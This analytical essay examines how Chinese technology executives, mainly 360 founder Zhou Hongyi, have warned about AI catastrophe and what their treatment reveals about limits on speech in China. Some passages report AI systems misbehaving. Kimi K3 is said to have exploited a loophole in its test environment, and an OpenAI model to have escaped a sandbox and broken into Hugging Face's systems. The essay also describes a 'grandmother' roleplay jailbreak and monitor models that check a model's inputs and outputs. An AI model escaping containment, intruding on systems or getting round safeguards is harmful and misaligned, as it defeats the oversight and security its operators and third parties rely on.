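# Chinese technology executives who warned of AI catastrophe, and what their treatment shows about the limits on such speech

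## Why a few outspoken Chinese executives matter as test cases

Since 2023, a few people who run or represent Chinese technology companies have publicly warned of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, including loss of control. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, was among the first, in February 2023. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, up to extinction. This could happen through loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

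Heads of leading American AI companies have warned of AI catastrophe for years. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named three Chinese signatories, all of whom held academic posts. The American warnings have since become more specific. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, and Elon Musk of xAI told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". Both remarks appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

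Their Chinese counterparts rarely speak like this, but neither do most heads of the largest American technology firms. The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack on AI and capitalism, collected their remarks in late 2024. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks), and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Alibaba's silence looks ordinary when compared with Amazon, which is optimistic about AI. The difference is more puzzling for companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose main business is building advanced models and whose American equivalents are OpenAI and Anthropic.

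By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three attached a condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. Anyone judging whether Chinese companies might agree has to start from what their leaders say, but those statements are a poor guide if the leaders can't speak freely.

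### How rare the warnings are

The Future of Life Institute's index compares nine companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Three are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. One of the index's 37 indicators covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders discuss catastrophic outcomes. According to the index, DeepSeek and its leadership do not discuss extreme risks, although some of its researchers have begun to. Alibaba's leaders "rarely engage" with the subject. Z.ai's corporate communications also omit it, but its chief executive, Zhang Peng, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, have both acknowledged a need to prepare for existential risks.

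Zhang is an exception. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually every mental task, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but nobody in the corporate leadership of the other eight companies had. So the only company head in the index to back the most restrictive demand was Chinese. Zhang also signed a Beijing statement from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists.

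The index omits Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and 360, and its evidence stops before a burst of debate in September 2026. The institute also sponsored the superintelligence letter, so it is grading companies partly on their response to its own campaign. Still, the index's entries fit what journalists describe. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) found high optimism about AI among Chinese policymakers and the public. It cited a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

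That survey measured the public's mood with a general question. A person can expect more good than harm from AI and still think a catastrophe possible. The reporter, Vivian Wang, gathered reasons for optimism that are mostly about daily life: free chatbots, driverless taxis, medical apps that shorten hospital queues, and several decades in which new technology made people richer. She adds that because officials promote AI as an engine of growth, they "may also be silencing" the pessimists. Contentment and censorship would both result in little public pessimism about AI, and the survey cannot be used to tell them apart.

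### Two explanations, and what each predicts

The low-concern explanation is that Chinese executives say little about AI catastrophe because they are not very worried about it. In one version, reported by Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, people in the industry see the dangers of the most advanced systems as less acute in China because Chinese developers are behind. But Thorbecke also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the closed environment where testers were running it, which weakens this argument.

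Another form of scepticism about AI safety warnings rests on confidence in the state. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing would probably respond to a rogue AI by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly describes policymakers who see AI as powerful but governable.

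Expectations about superintelligence may also matter. Chinese laboratory leaders now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little or no human help. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously and superintelligence much less so. Zhang Peng partly fits this description. According to The Standard's report *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*, he thought in September 2025 that AI might surpass people by 2030 only in some respects, and he called superintelligence too vague a concept for a timetable. He signed the call for a ban weeks later, so modest expectations evidently don't rule out concern.

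The constraint explanation holds that executives say little because speaking would be risky for them. Yaqiu Wang (2026) makes the fullest case for it in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*. She argues that founders have learned not to overstep by watching what happens to entrepreneurs who look too independent, and that the absence of open resistance to AI gives outsiders little evidence of what people believe. A milder version does not depend on fear. In *Mandate of AI*, the technology writer Afra Wang (2026) argues that the industry defines the future in Silicon Valley, whereas in China the state defines it and uses the industry to help carry it out. On that view, speaking publicly about the fate of humanity is outside a Chinese founder's role.

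The warnings executives do give, and the response to them, should differ depending on whether most executives stay quiet because they are constrained or because they have little concern. If they are constrained, those who speak should be cautious. They would pick an approved occasion, stay close to the official line (what Party and government leaders and documents are saying at the time), and avoid criticising policy. Warnings would become more common after officials had issued their own, and a speaker who went well past the official line would be punished, with anything from a deleted post or closed account to an investigation, a travel ban or detention. If most executives have little concern, speakers would show little of this caution. Warnings would be few and mostly mild, they would follow AI advances and accidents more closely than changes in official wording, and even a blunt one would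 usually go unpunished.

An unpunished warning is therefore weak evidence on its own. Executives who fear a sanction will mostly say things that don't attract one, so both explanations predict plenty of tolerated speech. It is more informative to know who spoke, exactly what they asked for, what officials were saying that month, and whether the speaker later changed tone. Both explanations can also be true at once, of different people or even of the same person.

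### How the state limits public speech

Platforms and regulators impose some of the limits on executives' speech, and other limits are unwritten. Deletion is the most visible limit. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars. According to Yaqiu Wang, they have also targeted articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned of AI lowering the quality of creative work. Authorities suspended the account of a law professor who had criticised surveillance. Worries about job losses and scams do circulate, though, especially when the writer presents them as matters of responsible governance. Wang's examples of censorship show how the system treats criticism of AI policy, but none concerns extinction or loss of control, so they don't show how it treats talk of catastrophe.

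Much of the filtering happens before censors delete anything. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal essay about living alongside AI systems with superhuman abilities, and it spread widely. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a passage in which Liu sketches two futures, one communist and one in which a few technology companies control most resources. Liu stops partway through the communist one, explaining that he is "worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". He then freely describes AI development as an arms race among people bent on destroying themselves. He was apparently much more worried about censorship of the political theory than of his remarks on AI. Warnings can also get lost amid enthusiasm for AI. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) thought that a tightly controlled media could easily drown out the Chinese experts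 who had begun to question the rush into AI.

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees both online content and generative AI. It works partly through campaigns lasting weeks or months, in which it tells platforms to clean up particular kinds of material. In February 2026 it announced a month-long campaign against AI misuse, misinformation and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments" (Jiang, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, 2026). "Negative sentiments" is a vague category, so an executive who predicts mass unemployment or worse can't be certain how a moderator will interpret the prediction. Another campaign that year lasted two months and targeted the "malicious hyping" of information about companies (Central Cyberspace Administration, *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright" Special Campaign*, 2026).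 It may protect executives from hostile posts, but it may also discourage them from saying that a rival's model is dangerous.

The CAC polices what founders post online and also inspects the AI products their companies depend on. This double role probably matters more than any one campaign. In April 2026 the agency opened a four-month drive against AI-made disinformation, which also checked whether large models had complied with registration rules and had safety reviews in place, as Xinhua reported in *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Chinese law also requires providers and users of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". This requirement applies to what AI services produce, not to what founders say at conferences, but it gives every AI company a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

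Private entrepreneurs also face risks that no regulation spells out. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, withdrew from public view for years after criticising financial regulators, and in 2026 the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while they investigated its sale to Meta. Neither Ma nor the Manus executives had said anything about AI catastrophe, but other founders learned from their cases how much the state can do to them, and they cannot know in advance which subjects will provoke it. Officials can also give companies direct instructions. In early 2025 they told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, according to a Reuters report that the Future of Life Institute cites. This makes it hard to infer what DeepSeek's leaders believe from how little they say publicly.

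Some official positions may give executives protection when they warn about AI. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is a national advisory body whose members, including business figures, submit policy proposals each March. A member who raises a danger there is advising the government, as the position calls for. Zhou Hongyi was a member when he gave his warning in 2023. How far this protection extends is uncertain. The Party has the decisive say over who joins and can have a member removed. It may prefer people it already trusts to stay within bounds, in which case that trust, more than the seat, would explain why members can speak safely.

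Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the bounds of acceptable discussion as fuzzy. It argues that intellectuals have considerable leeway where the top leadership has not settled on a clear opinion, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think. It also cautions that a prominent person may be repeating a message on instruction. The essay is about scientists, and executives probably have less leeway because they have a company to lose.

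### Which statements count

A statement is relevant here if it concerns large-scale harm from AI itself and the speaker runs, has run, or speaks publicly for a technology company. This excludes professors' warnings, complaints about deepfakes or fraud, and fears that China will fall behind the United States. Statements about job losses are borderline and count only when the speaker describes a shock to society as a whole. Former executives have less at stake than someone whose company will soon need the regulator's approval.

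The statements also differ in what they call for. Some only describe a danger. A 2026 DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that the behaviour of AI agents (systems that act on their own) can be "untrustworthy", as Thorbecke reports. Other statements call for safeguards, such as testing, technical controls or new rules, while development continues. A few, including the superintelligence letter that Zhang Peng signed, call for development to slow or stop. The pause letter, an open letter of March 2023, requested a six-month halt in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

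An executive who warns that AI is dangerous has official precedent, since Xi Jinping himself has said that AI must stay under human control. A request for safeguards also fits the policy of a government that already regulates AI closely. But a call for a slowdown conflicts with the government's goal of having AI reach 90% of Chinese society by 2030. When Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). If officials tolerated an executive's call to slow down, that would therefore reveal far more about the limits on speech than their tolerance of a general warning. The timing also matters, because Zhang signed almost a year before the ministry's reply.

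Many speeches mix these elements, and the alarming part can mislead. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up.

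## Zhou Hongyi's warning of February 2023

Zhou Hongyi also sounded an alarm about AI and then asked for more of it. Zhou, born in 1970, belongs to China's first generation of internet entrepreneurs. In 1998 he founded 3721, a search service that Yahoo later bought, and in 2005 he co-founded 360, also known as Qihoo 360. The company makes antivirus software, a web browser and other security products, and its shares trade in Shanghai. It earns money by protecting people from digital threats, so Zhou has a commercial reason to talk about them.

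On 23 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Shi (2023) reported Zhou's view that the chatbot was likely to develop self-awareness that would threaten the human race. Shi wrote the article, *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*, for Yicai Global, an English-language financial news service, and took the remarks from The Paper, a Chinese online news outlet. Zhou reasoned that hundreds of billions of parameters would give ChatGPT abilities its designers could not predict. He thought the security questions it raised were more social and ethical than technical.

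The rest of the article is much less alarming. Zhou pointed out that hackers had already used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, and he described 360's research into detecting them. He called the chatbot a strong productivity tool and said the technology would decide whether China fell behind or caught up with other nations over the next decade. He thought Chinese companies were not as far behind Microsoft and Google as people imagined. He hoped China would have world-leading chatbots in two to three years, and concluded that the work deserved full support.

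Shi paraphrases Zhou in English from a report in The Paper and quotes none of his claim about self-awareness. The strength of the claim is uncertain, because the headline uses "could" and the opening sentence uses "likely". The Paper's article might resolve this, but about ten searches found neither it nor any other report of the remark. Shi also doesn't say on what occasion Zhou spoke. It would help to know whether he was speaking at an officially approved event or volunteering the thought online, because a cautious executive would prefer the former.

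### What he had said in 2019

Zhou had already talked about the dangers of AI in May 2019, in a speech at the third World Intelligence Congress, a government-backed technology event in Tianjin. According to 21CTO's *Why AI Needs Human Ethics*, a short summary for software developers, he warned that AI systems built without humanistic thinking could become tragic. He asked who should take control of an unmanned system when its sensors fail or an attacker compromises them. He said that facial recognition had flaws caused by its training data, and he wanted specialist security firms to attack even the most advanced AI systems before launch to expose faults early. He also announced that many of 360's security businesses would move to Tianjin.

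The summary is a weak source. It has Zhou saying that technology must stay ahead of ethics and law, which is an odd position for a speech about ethics and may be a garbled complaint that technology had already got ahead of them. If the rest is accurate, in 2019 he was worried about people losing control of particular machines through bad sensors, bad data or hackers. In 2023 he added the self-aware machine, the threat to all of humanity and the deadline.

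The earlier speech went further in one respect, as it included a request for testing by outsiders before release. This concrete safeguard would have applied to Chinese developers as much as to anyone else, and it would also have brought business to firms like 360. Shi reports no comparable request in 2023.

### From parameters to a threat

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion of them. Zhou was right that designers can't foresee everything such a model will be able to do, because they train it mainly to predict text and don't program its abilities one by one. By 2023 researchers had documented tasks that larger models could do and small ones couldn't, although they disagreed about how suddenly these abilities appeared.

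Zhou supported his case by contrasting ChatGPT with all earlier AI, which he said had matched keywords to ready-made answers without understanding or encoding any knowledge. That describes many customer-service chatbots but not AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Others in China thought ChatGPT was hardly a break with the past. The philosopher 徐 (2023), of Fudan University in Shanghai, described it in *常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* as old chatbot technology joined to deep learning and fed enormous amounts of human text. In 徐's tests, it could not portray the inner conflicts of literary characters and fell back on stock patterns of dialogue. On this view, fluent answers do not show that a mind is developing. But tests of one early chatbot are a poor guide to what its successors might do, and Zhou's forecast must have been about successors, since it looked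 two to three years ahead.

The argument does not show that self-awareness is likely. Designers can't predict a model's abilities, so they can't rule out self-awareness, but one could use the same reasoning to forecast any other ability. The argument also gives no reason to expect self-awareness within two to three years. Zhou may have had a reason for choosing that period, but Shi does not report one.

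"Self-awareness" can mean accurate knowledge of oneself or subjective experience. *人工意识* (林, 2025), a Peking University professor's introduction to machine consciousness, defines consciousness as awareness of one's own existence, thoughts and surroundings together with subjective experience, such as the sour taste of a lemon. A model might learn to describe its own situation accurately without experiencing anything. Testers can check the description, but there is no agreed test for the experience. Zhou's vocabulary may explain why he moved so quickly from the first meaning to the second. In *Dialogue with Zhou Hongyi*, a machine-translated article about his company's AI plans, he treats ChatGPT as the turning point towards "strong" AI, a term that Chinese writers often use for a machine with a mind. If he believed that strong AI had begun to arrive, he would not have needed a separate argument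 for self-awareness.

Self-awareness alone would not make an AI a threat either. The system would also need a reason to harm people and some means of doing it, and in February 2023 ChatGPT could only produce text. A few months later, another Fudan philosopher, 汪 (2023), asked in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* whether an AI with humanlike consciousness, but without the body's limits on memory and stamina, would displace humans from their dominant position. Superior ability would give such a system the means to harm people, but not a motive.

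A system with no awareness can also be dangerous if it pursues a goal by harmful methods or if criminals use it. Zhou later came to share this view, saying in an October 2026 interview, 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI*, that AI does not need consciousness to turn on people.

A more modest argument doesn't depend on self-awareness. If designers can't predict what a larger model will be able to do, they should test it before release and be ready to withdraw it. Zhou had proposed something close to this in Tianjin, and it would have been a better basis for a warning.

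### An American danger and a Chinese opportunity

Zhou warned about ChatGPT, an American product that OpenAI did not offer in China. By his reasoning, though, a Chinese model with as many parameters would be just as unpredictable. He hoped that Chinese companies would have world-leading models in two to three years, the same period in which he expected ChatGPT to become a threat to humanity. Shi reports no attempt to reconcile the two forecasts. The reason Zhou gave for wanting Chinese models was national competitiveness. He could instead have argued that the technology was coming anyway and that China would be safer with its own version, as some American developers argue about their own country.

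Zhou's company, 360, was also developing a chatbot. *Chinese Internet Security Giant 360 Soars on Plan to Launch ChatGPT-Like Bot* (Dou, 2023) reports that 360 announced on 7 February that it would launch a demonstration product as soon as possible. Its shares rose that day by the exchange's 10% limit, to 8.02 yuan. By 30 March, the day after Zhou showed a prototype to an audience, they were at 16.85 yuan (Yicai Global, 2023). The rise began before Zhou's warning, which probably had little to do with it. Still, 360 stood to gain if people believed Zhou that ChatGPT was both very powerful and dangerous, because investors would value a Chinese equivalent more highly and customers would want protection.

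360 was still researching a knowledge base for automatically monitoring and detecting AI-generated attacks. Although Zhou called the problem social and ethical, this technical project is the only remedy in Shi's article. It could help against phishing but would do nothing about a self-aware machine.

Zhou may still have been sincere. People who run security companies often think about threats, and he was talking about AI's dangers years before he had a chatbot to sell. But because he had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, he is a less useful test case than an executive whose warnings go against his own interests.

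As a member of the CPPCC, Zhou had a more formal way to raise the danger. 界面新闻's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* summarised his proposals for the annual political meetings that began on 4 March, less than two weeks after his warning. He asked for closer cooperation between technology companies and scientific institutions, open-source projects to build large AI models, and better online software services for small firms. The summary does not mention a threat to humanity.

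Zhou seems more likely to have made this omission because he did not take his own forecast very literally, or cared more about getting support for Chinese models, than because of constraints on speech. He may have thought the subject unsuitable for a formal proposal, but if he had been afraid of it, he would hardly have discussed it with the national press days earlier.

### How people received it

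The Paper and Yicai both belong to state-owned media groups in Shanghai, so editors under Party supervision considered the remarks fit to publish. Yicai's editors put the threat to mankind in the headline. The English article was still online in late 2026.

On 24 February, the day after the article appeared, the science ministry promised strong support for AI, according to Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). The promise matched the appeal at the end of Zhou's remarks, though there is no sign that the ministry was replying to him.

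No rebuttal naming Zhou has come to light, nor any mockery of him. Some commentators rejected the general idea. In mid-March 夏 and 谢 (2023) interviewed the economist Zhu Jiaming for the China News Service, a state news agency. Zhu thought it was too early to talk of a threat to humanity, saw people and AI as friendly competitors, and advised against playing up panic. This was ordinary disagreement, and the discussion continued. The Fudan essay about AI taking humanity's throne came out in May, and in August a Global Times editor's note warned that generative AI could bring devastating disaster to society if it got out of control (马, 2023, *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕,业内大咖谈AI时代“数字安全格局*).

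There is no known deletion or official rebuke either, but this is weak evidence that neither happened. None of the ten or so searches for coverage of the warning looked specifically for one, and even a thorough search could only find a public reprimand that stayed online. It would miss a post that censors removed within hours, an instruction to editors, or a telephone call to the company. Search engines also cover Chinese social media poorly, so users could have ridiculed Zhou at length without leaving anything easy to find three years later.

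Zhou's continued access to official platforms is better evidence. On 25 March he spoke at the China Development Forum, which is organised by a research centre of the State Council, China's cabinet (China Banking News, 2023). The organisers would be unlikely to host a speaker whom the authorities had seriously punished a month earlier. He may still have been asked privately to soften his tone. By 30 March he was telling Global Times that AI development "should not stop", but he had already asked for support for that development in February, so the remark does not show that anyone had pressured him.

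### After the deadline

The period Zhou named ended in February 2026. ChatGPT had not become a threat to human survival by then, so that part of his forecast was wrong.

Zhou's claim about self-awareness is harder to judge. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI, according to Entrepreneur. He expected systems that only seem conscious within two to three years, and he considered them dangerous because people would be taken in by them. A month later 林 reported that surveys found the public generally believed chatbots were conscious, while experts generally believed they were not. The linguist Emily Bender told National Geographic that people who see a mind in these systems are imagining it. These are expert judgements, not measurements, and another researcher in the same article conceded that nobody understands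 how self-awareness arises even in humans. Zhou's claim therefore can't be disproved, but there was no good evidence for it.

His hope for Chinese chatbots was closer to what happened. By October 2026 he was telling 钛媒体 that Chinese models had at least reached the threshold of the world's top tier, although China still had much less computing power than the leading foreign companies.

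## Zhou Hongyi after the warning, March 2023 to 2026

Zhou spent most of his speech at the China Development Forum on 25 March 2023 praising AI. According to China Banking News, he said that GPT, the family of OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, was "a new industrial revolution" that mattered more than the internet or the iPhone. He compared large models to power plants that run on data instead of coal, and predicted that every company and individual would have a customised one. He thought China was two to three years behind GPT-4 but saw no insurmountable technical barriers. He considered severe unemployment unlikely in the near future because AI could not yet replace human decision-making, emotions or imagination.

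Zhou also predicted that some model between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would "develop consciousness and become a new life form". He said future models might upgrade themselves exponentially and that humans would face security challenges they could not predict. A month after saying that ChatGPT might threaten mankind, he was saying something similar at an official event, so probably no one in authority had told him to drop the subject.

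The forecast had become safer to make, though, because it now relied on version numbers, which have no dates attached, instead of the two to three years he had given in February. China Banking News also doesn't report him calling the new life form a threat to humanity.

### His reply to the pause letter

On 30 March Zhou responded to the pause letter, which some Chinese scientists had signed, in a post on the social network Weibo. *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks* (Liu, 2023), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that Zhou had dismissed the letter's concerns. He argued that the biggest security risk would be not developing such models, because they would raise productivity and make countries more competitive. He also thought it was too early to worry because Chinese companies were still two years behind GPT-4. Global Times also reported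 his view that AI's evolution was "no longer subject to individual will" and his hope that people working with computers would become "Homo sapiens 2.0".

Both state newspapers left out the post's forecast of conscious AI. Jiang, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, reported for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba, that Zhou had again predicted consciousness in GPT-6 to GPT-8, and perhaps a new species. Zhou wrote that "no one has a definitive answer" on how humans should deal with the security challenges. Someone who read only China Daily would think he had no long-term worries. The editors may have preferred an upbeat message, or may have kept their articles short. Censorship is a weaker explanation, because Zhou published the forecast from his official account, and Yicai had put the threat to mankind in a headline five weeks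 before.

The two-year gap was a reason to think that Chinese models were not yet dangerous. But Zhou expected the conscious system to come from OpenAI, so the danger could still be near, and being behind would not make China any safer from it. The gap also gave China no reason to fear the pause. The letter called for a halt only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which no Chinese company could yet match, and a six-month halt might have let Chinese companies close a quarter of the gap. Zhou wrote that a moratorium would not hinder China. He clearly rejected any suggestion that China should slow down, but he may not have minded much if the Americans did.

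His remark about individual will is closer to a serious objection. Andrew Ng, a prominent American AI researcher whom Jiang also quotes, called the pause "a terrible idea" and thought it unrealistic unless governments stepped in. But a technology that may produce a new species is more worrying if nobody can stop it.

The claim that lack of development is the greatest risk depends on what "security" means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both security against enemies and safety from accidents. A country that lags in AI may well be less secure against its rivals. But the pause letter was about humanity, and it doesn't follow that humanity is safer when everyone develops AI faster.

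### When the gap closed

In June 2023, Zhou's company 360 opened public testing of its large model, Smart Brain. Li's *360 releases Smart Brain* reports that at the launch Zhou recalled saying ChatGPT was two years ahead of Chinese models, and told the audience, "now I want to take back that statement". He thought Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5 in many respects and were approaching GPT-4 much faster than expected.

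Less than three months earlier, Zhou had given the gap as his reason for not worrying. Once he withdrew the estimate, he should have either started to worry or given another reason not to, but Li reports neither. The launch was about the model's ten core capabilities, its drawings and videos, and "digital humans", animated characters that can hold a conversation.

Zhou could have defended himself by pointing out that he had not said Chinese models equalled GPT-4, and that he expected consciousness only two or more generations after it. A product launch is also an unlikely place for a warning. Still, he dropped the estimate easily, which suggests that he had never based a considered judgement of risk on it.

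### Language models in a cage

Zhou was somewhat more cautious again in July 2023, when he advised Chinese government bodies and companies to "keep LLMs in a cage" when they started using them. LLMs (large language models) are the type of AI behind ChatGPT. According to Shen's *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models*, Zhou said organisations should keep the models separate from their existing business and treat them as a "co-pilot".

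An organisation following this advice would run the model as a separate service. An employee could ask it to draft a contract or summarise a report, then read the result and decide what to do. The model would have no connection that let it change a customer's account, pay an invoice or operate a machine. If it invented a fact, someone could throw the draft away, whereas the same mistake by a model built into the organisation's operations might pass straight into other systems. Zhou said that in his experience models built into operations "could be hard to restrain".

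The cage limits what a model is connected to, and only while an organisation is getting used to the model. It doesn't limit how capable developers make the model, and it gives little protection if the model's output misleads the person checking it. China had at least 79 large language models by the end of May 2023, and Shen doesn't report Zhou asking for fewer. He complained that they were "unreliable", a much weaker claim than that they might become a new species.

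The CAC, which polices online speech, co-organised the conference with the Beijing city government and the industry ministry. Zhou's call there for caution about a favoured technology was hardly bold, because a regulator has little reason to object when a businessman tells customers to be careful.

### A disaster in the newspaper's words

Zhou had an even more favourable platform in August 2023, at the Internet Security Conference in Beijing. DoNews's *周鸿祎:AI不能完全取代人* (2026) confirms that 360's Internet Security Center and the Internet Society of China, an industry association, co-founded the event in 2013. 马's report for the Chinese edition of Global Times began with the editor's note about devastating disaster if generative AI got out of control. Zhou's own wording was milder than the newspaper's.

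Zhou described a "grandmother loophole" in ChatGPT, which would refuse to give out Windows licence keys but could be made to provide them if a user asked it to play a grandmother who used to recite keys as a lullaby. He also warned that a model might invent a cancer diagnosis from a medical scan, with disastrous results for the patient. He proposed that a second, smaller AI model check the requests going into the large one and the answers coming out. The small model could recognise a question about bombs or crime without knowing about either, so a trick like the grandmother request could extract nothing dangerous from it.

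He also said that 360 was training a model to distinguish real cyberattacks from false alarms. He claimed that its accuracy had passed 96 to 97%, compared with a little over 80% for a good human analyst. 360 would put it into use once its accuracy reached 99%.

Zhou was probably choosing examples that would interest an audience of people who buy and sell security products. A CAC official also spoke at the conference, about inaccurate output and training data with unacceptable values, and her presence might have made him careful. That seems less likely, because he had made his forecast about consciousness at a State Council forum in March, and here a state newspaper was using stronger language than he was.

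### Proposals and official posts

Zhou left his warning out of his proposals to the CPPCC in March 2023, but a year later he made AI security one of his subjects. In China Daily's *Adviser urges focus on AI security* (2024), which 360 reposted on its user forum, he said AI had developed at an unimaginable speed and its technical, content and ethical problems posed "significant dangers". He said criminals could use deepfakes for fraud, and an attacker could use AI to sabotage a country's political and national security systems. He proposed that China draft security standards for large models and evaluate the models to prevent misuse.

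This was a request for safeguards that would have applied to Chinese companies, including 360. The dangers he listed all involve people misusing AI. He left out an AI that people cannot stop, which had been the more alarming part of his forecasts a year before. In another interview in the same repost, he gave avoiding restrictions on China in future international competition as a reason to take the security of large models seriously.

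By the 2025 session DeepSeek's models had become popular. Zhou told the state broadcaster CGTN that the country therefore had to pay attention to AI security, and that he and others had suggested it use "a related security model", according to CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*, a collection of executives' remarks. His company, 360, had such a model, and in mid-2024 he had announced that buyers of its standard products would get it free, China Daily reported. CEOInterviews summarises his 2025 and 2026 proposals as "AI plus security", including using AI to simulate attacks on company networks and find weak points.

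In November 2024 Zhou also gained an official role in AI governance. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body whose founders include China's national cyber-emergency centre, Alibaba and Tencent, set up a committee on AI. China Daily (2024) lists Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as its chief chairman, and Zhou as one of several other chairs, along with the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Jiang and Cao (2024), in *Wuzhen Summit*, expected the committee to promote China's perspective on how to govern AI.

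Zhou was the only chair elected as an entrepreneur, according to 任 and 杨's (2024) interview with him for China Securities Journal, *360集团创始人周鸿祎:把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*. Asked about the dangers of AI, he said that conventional security tools could deal with software flaws and malicious code, but that voice-cloning fraud and invented answers required "using models to control models". He said AI was meant to work with people, not replace them, and that those who didn't embrace it would fall behind. Belt and Road Portal's *China Focus* reported that at the same summit he looked forward to care robots, self-driving cars and a digital tutor for every student.

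A year later the committee made 360's chief scientist, Pan Jianfeng, a vice-chair. 环球网's *360首席科学家潘剑锋当选世界互联网大会人工智能专委会副主任委员* (2025) still describes Zhou as the only entrepreneur among the chairs. The appointments show that Zhou's 2023 forecasts had not made him unacceptable to official institutions. They show less about how much a chair may say, because in late 2024 he was talking about problems he considered solvable.

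### From conscious models to disobedient agents

Zhou's tone became more urgent in 2026, as AI agents spread. An agent combines a language model with tools such as a web browser or a company's database. In April he told a meeting of the Internet Society of China that China could have ten billion agents within three to five years. 环球网's *周鸿祎谈AI风险* (2026) reports that he wanted security agents to guard against new kinds of attack and the unpredictable behaviour of other agents.

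At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Zhou called agents, software that can carry out tasks by itself, a "new species". In 2023 he had used the phrase for conscious successors to GPT-4. He added that preventing misuse and loss of control was a shared global concern, and that AI must remain safe, trustworthy, reliable and controllable, according to 证券时报's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026).

That month OpenAI disclosed that one of its most advanced models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other computers, during a test of its security abilities. The model exploited flaws to get out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhou called this a watershed for AI safety and put the risk from agents at ten times the risk from models, as 凤凰网's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI智能体逃逸事故* (2026) reported. He described the accident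 as "goal-driven loss of control", in which an agent bears no malice but does something nobody predicted in order to complete its task, and said people were wrong to think the AI had "awakened". He said there would be more such attacks if the industry kept relaxing safety constraints.

This explained the danger better than his February 2023 warning did, because an agent has a goal that can lead it to do harm and the tools to do it. 凤凰网 doesn't report Zhou mentioning that he had once predicted an awakening himself.

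In September he told a security forum in Tianjin that organisations must control agents throughout their life cycle, with mechanisms to audit them, intervene and block their actions, according to Yicai's Chinese-language site (2026). A few days later the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, carried a video programme about the OpenAI accident. 求是网's *智能体时代,如何保障安全* (2026) introduces the programme with two opposing opinions, that the model had awakened or that OpenAI had staged the incident for publicity, and invites Zhou to give his own. The invitation suggests that the authorities did not consider him an alarmist.

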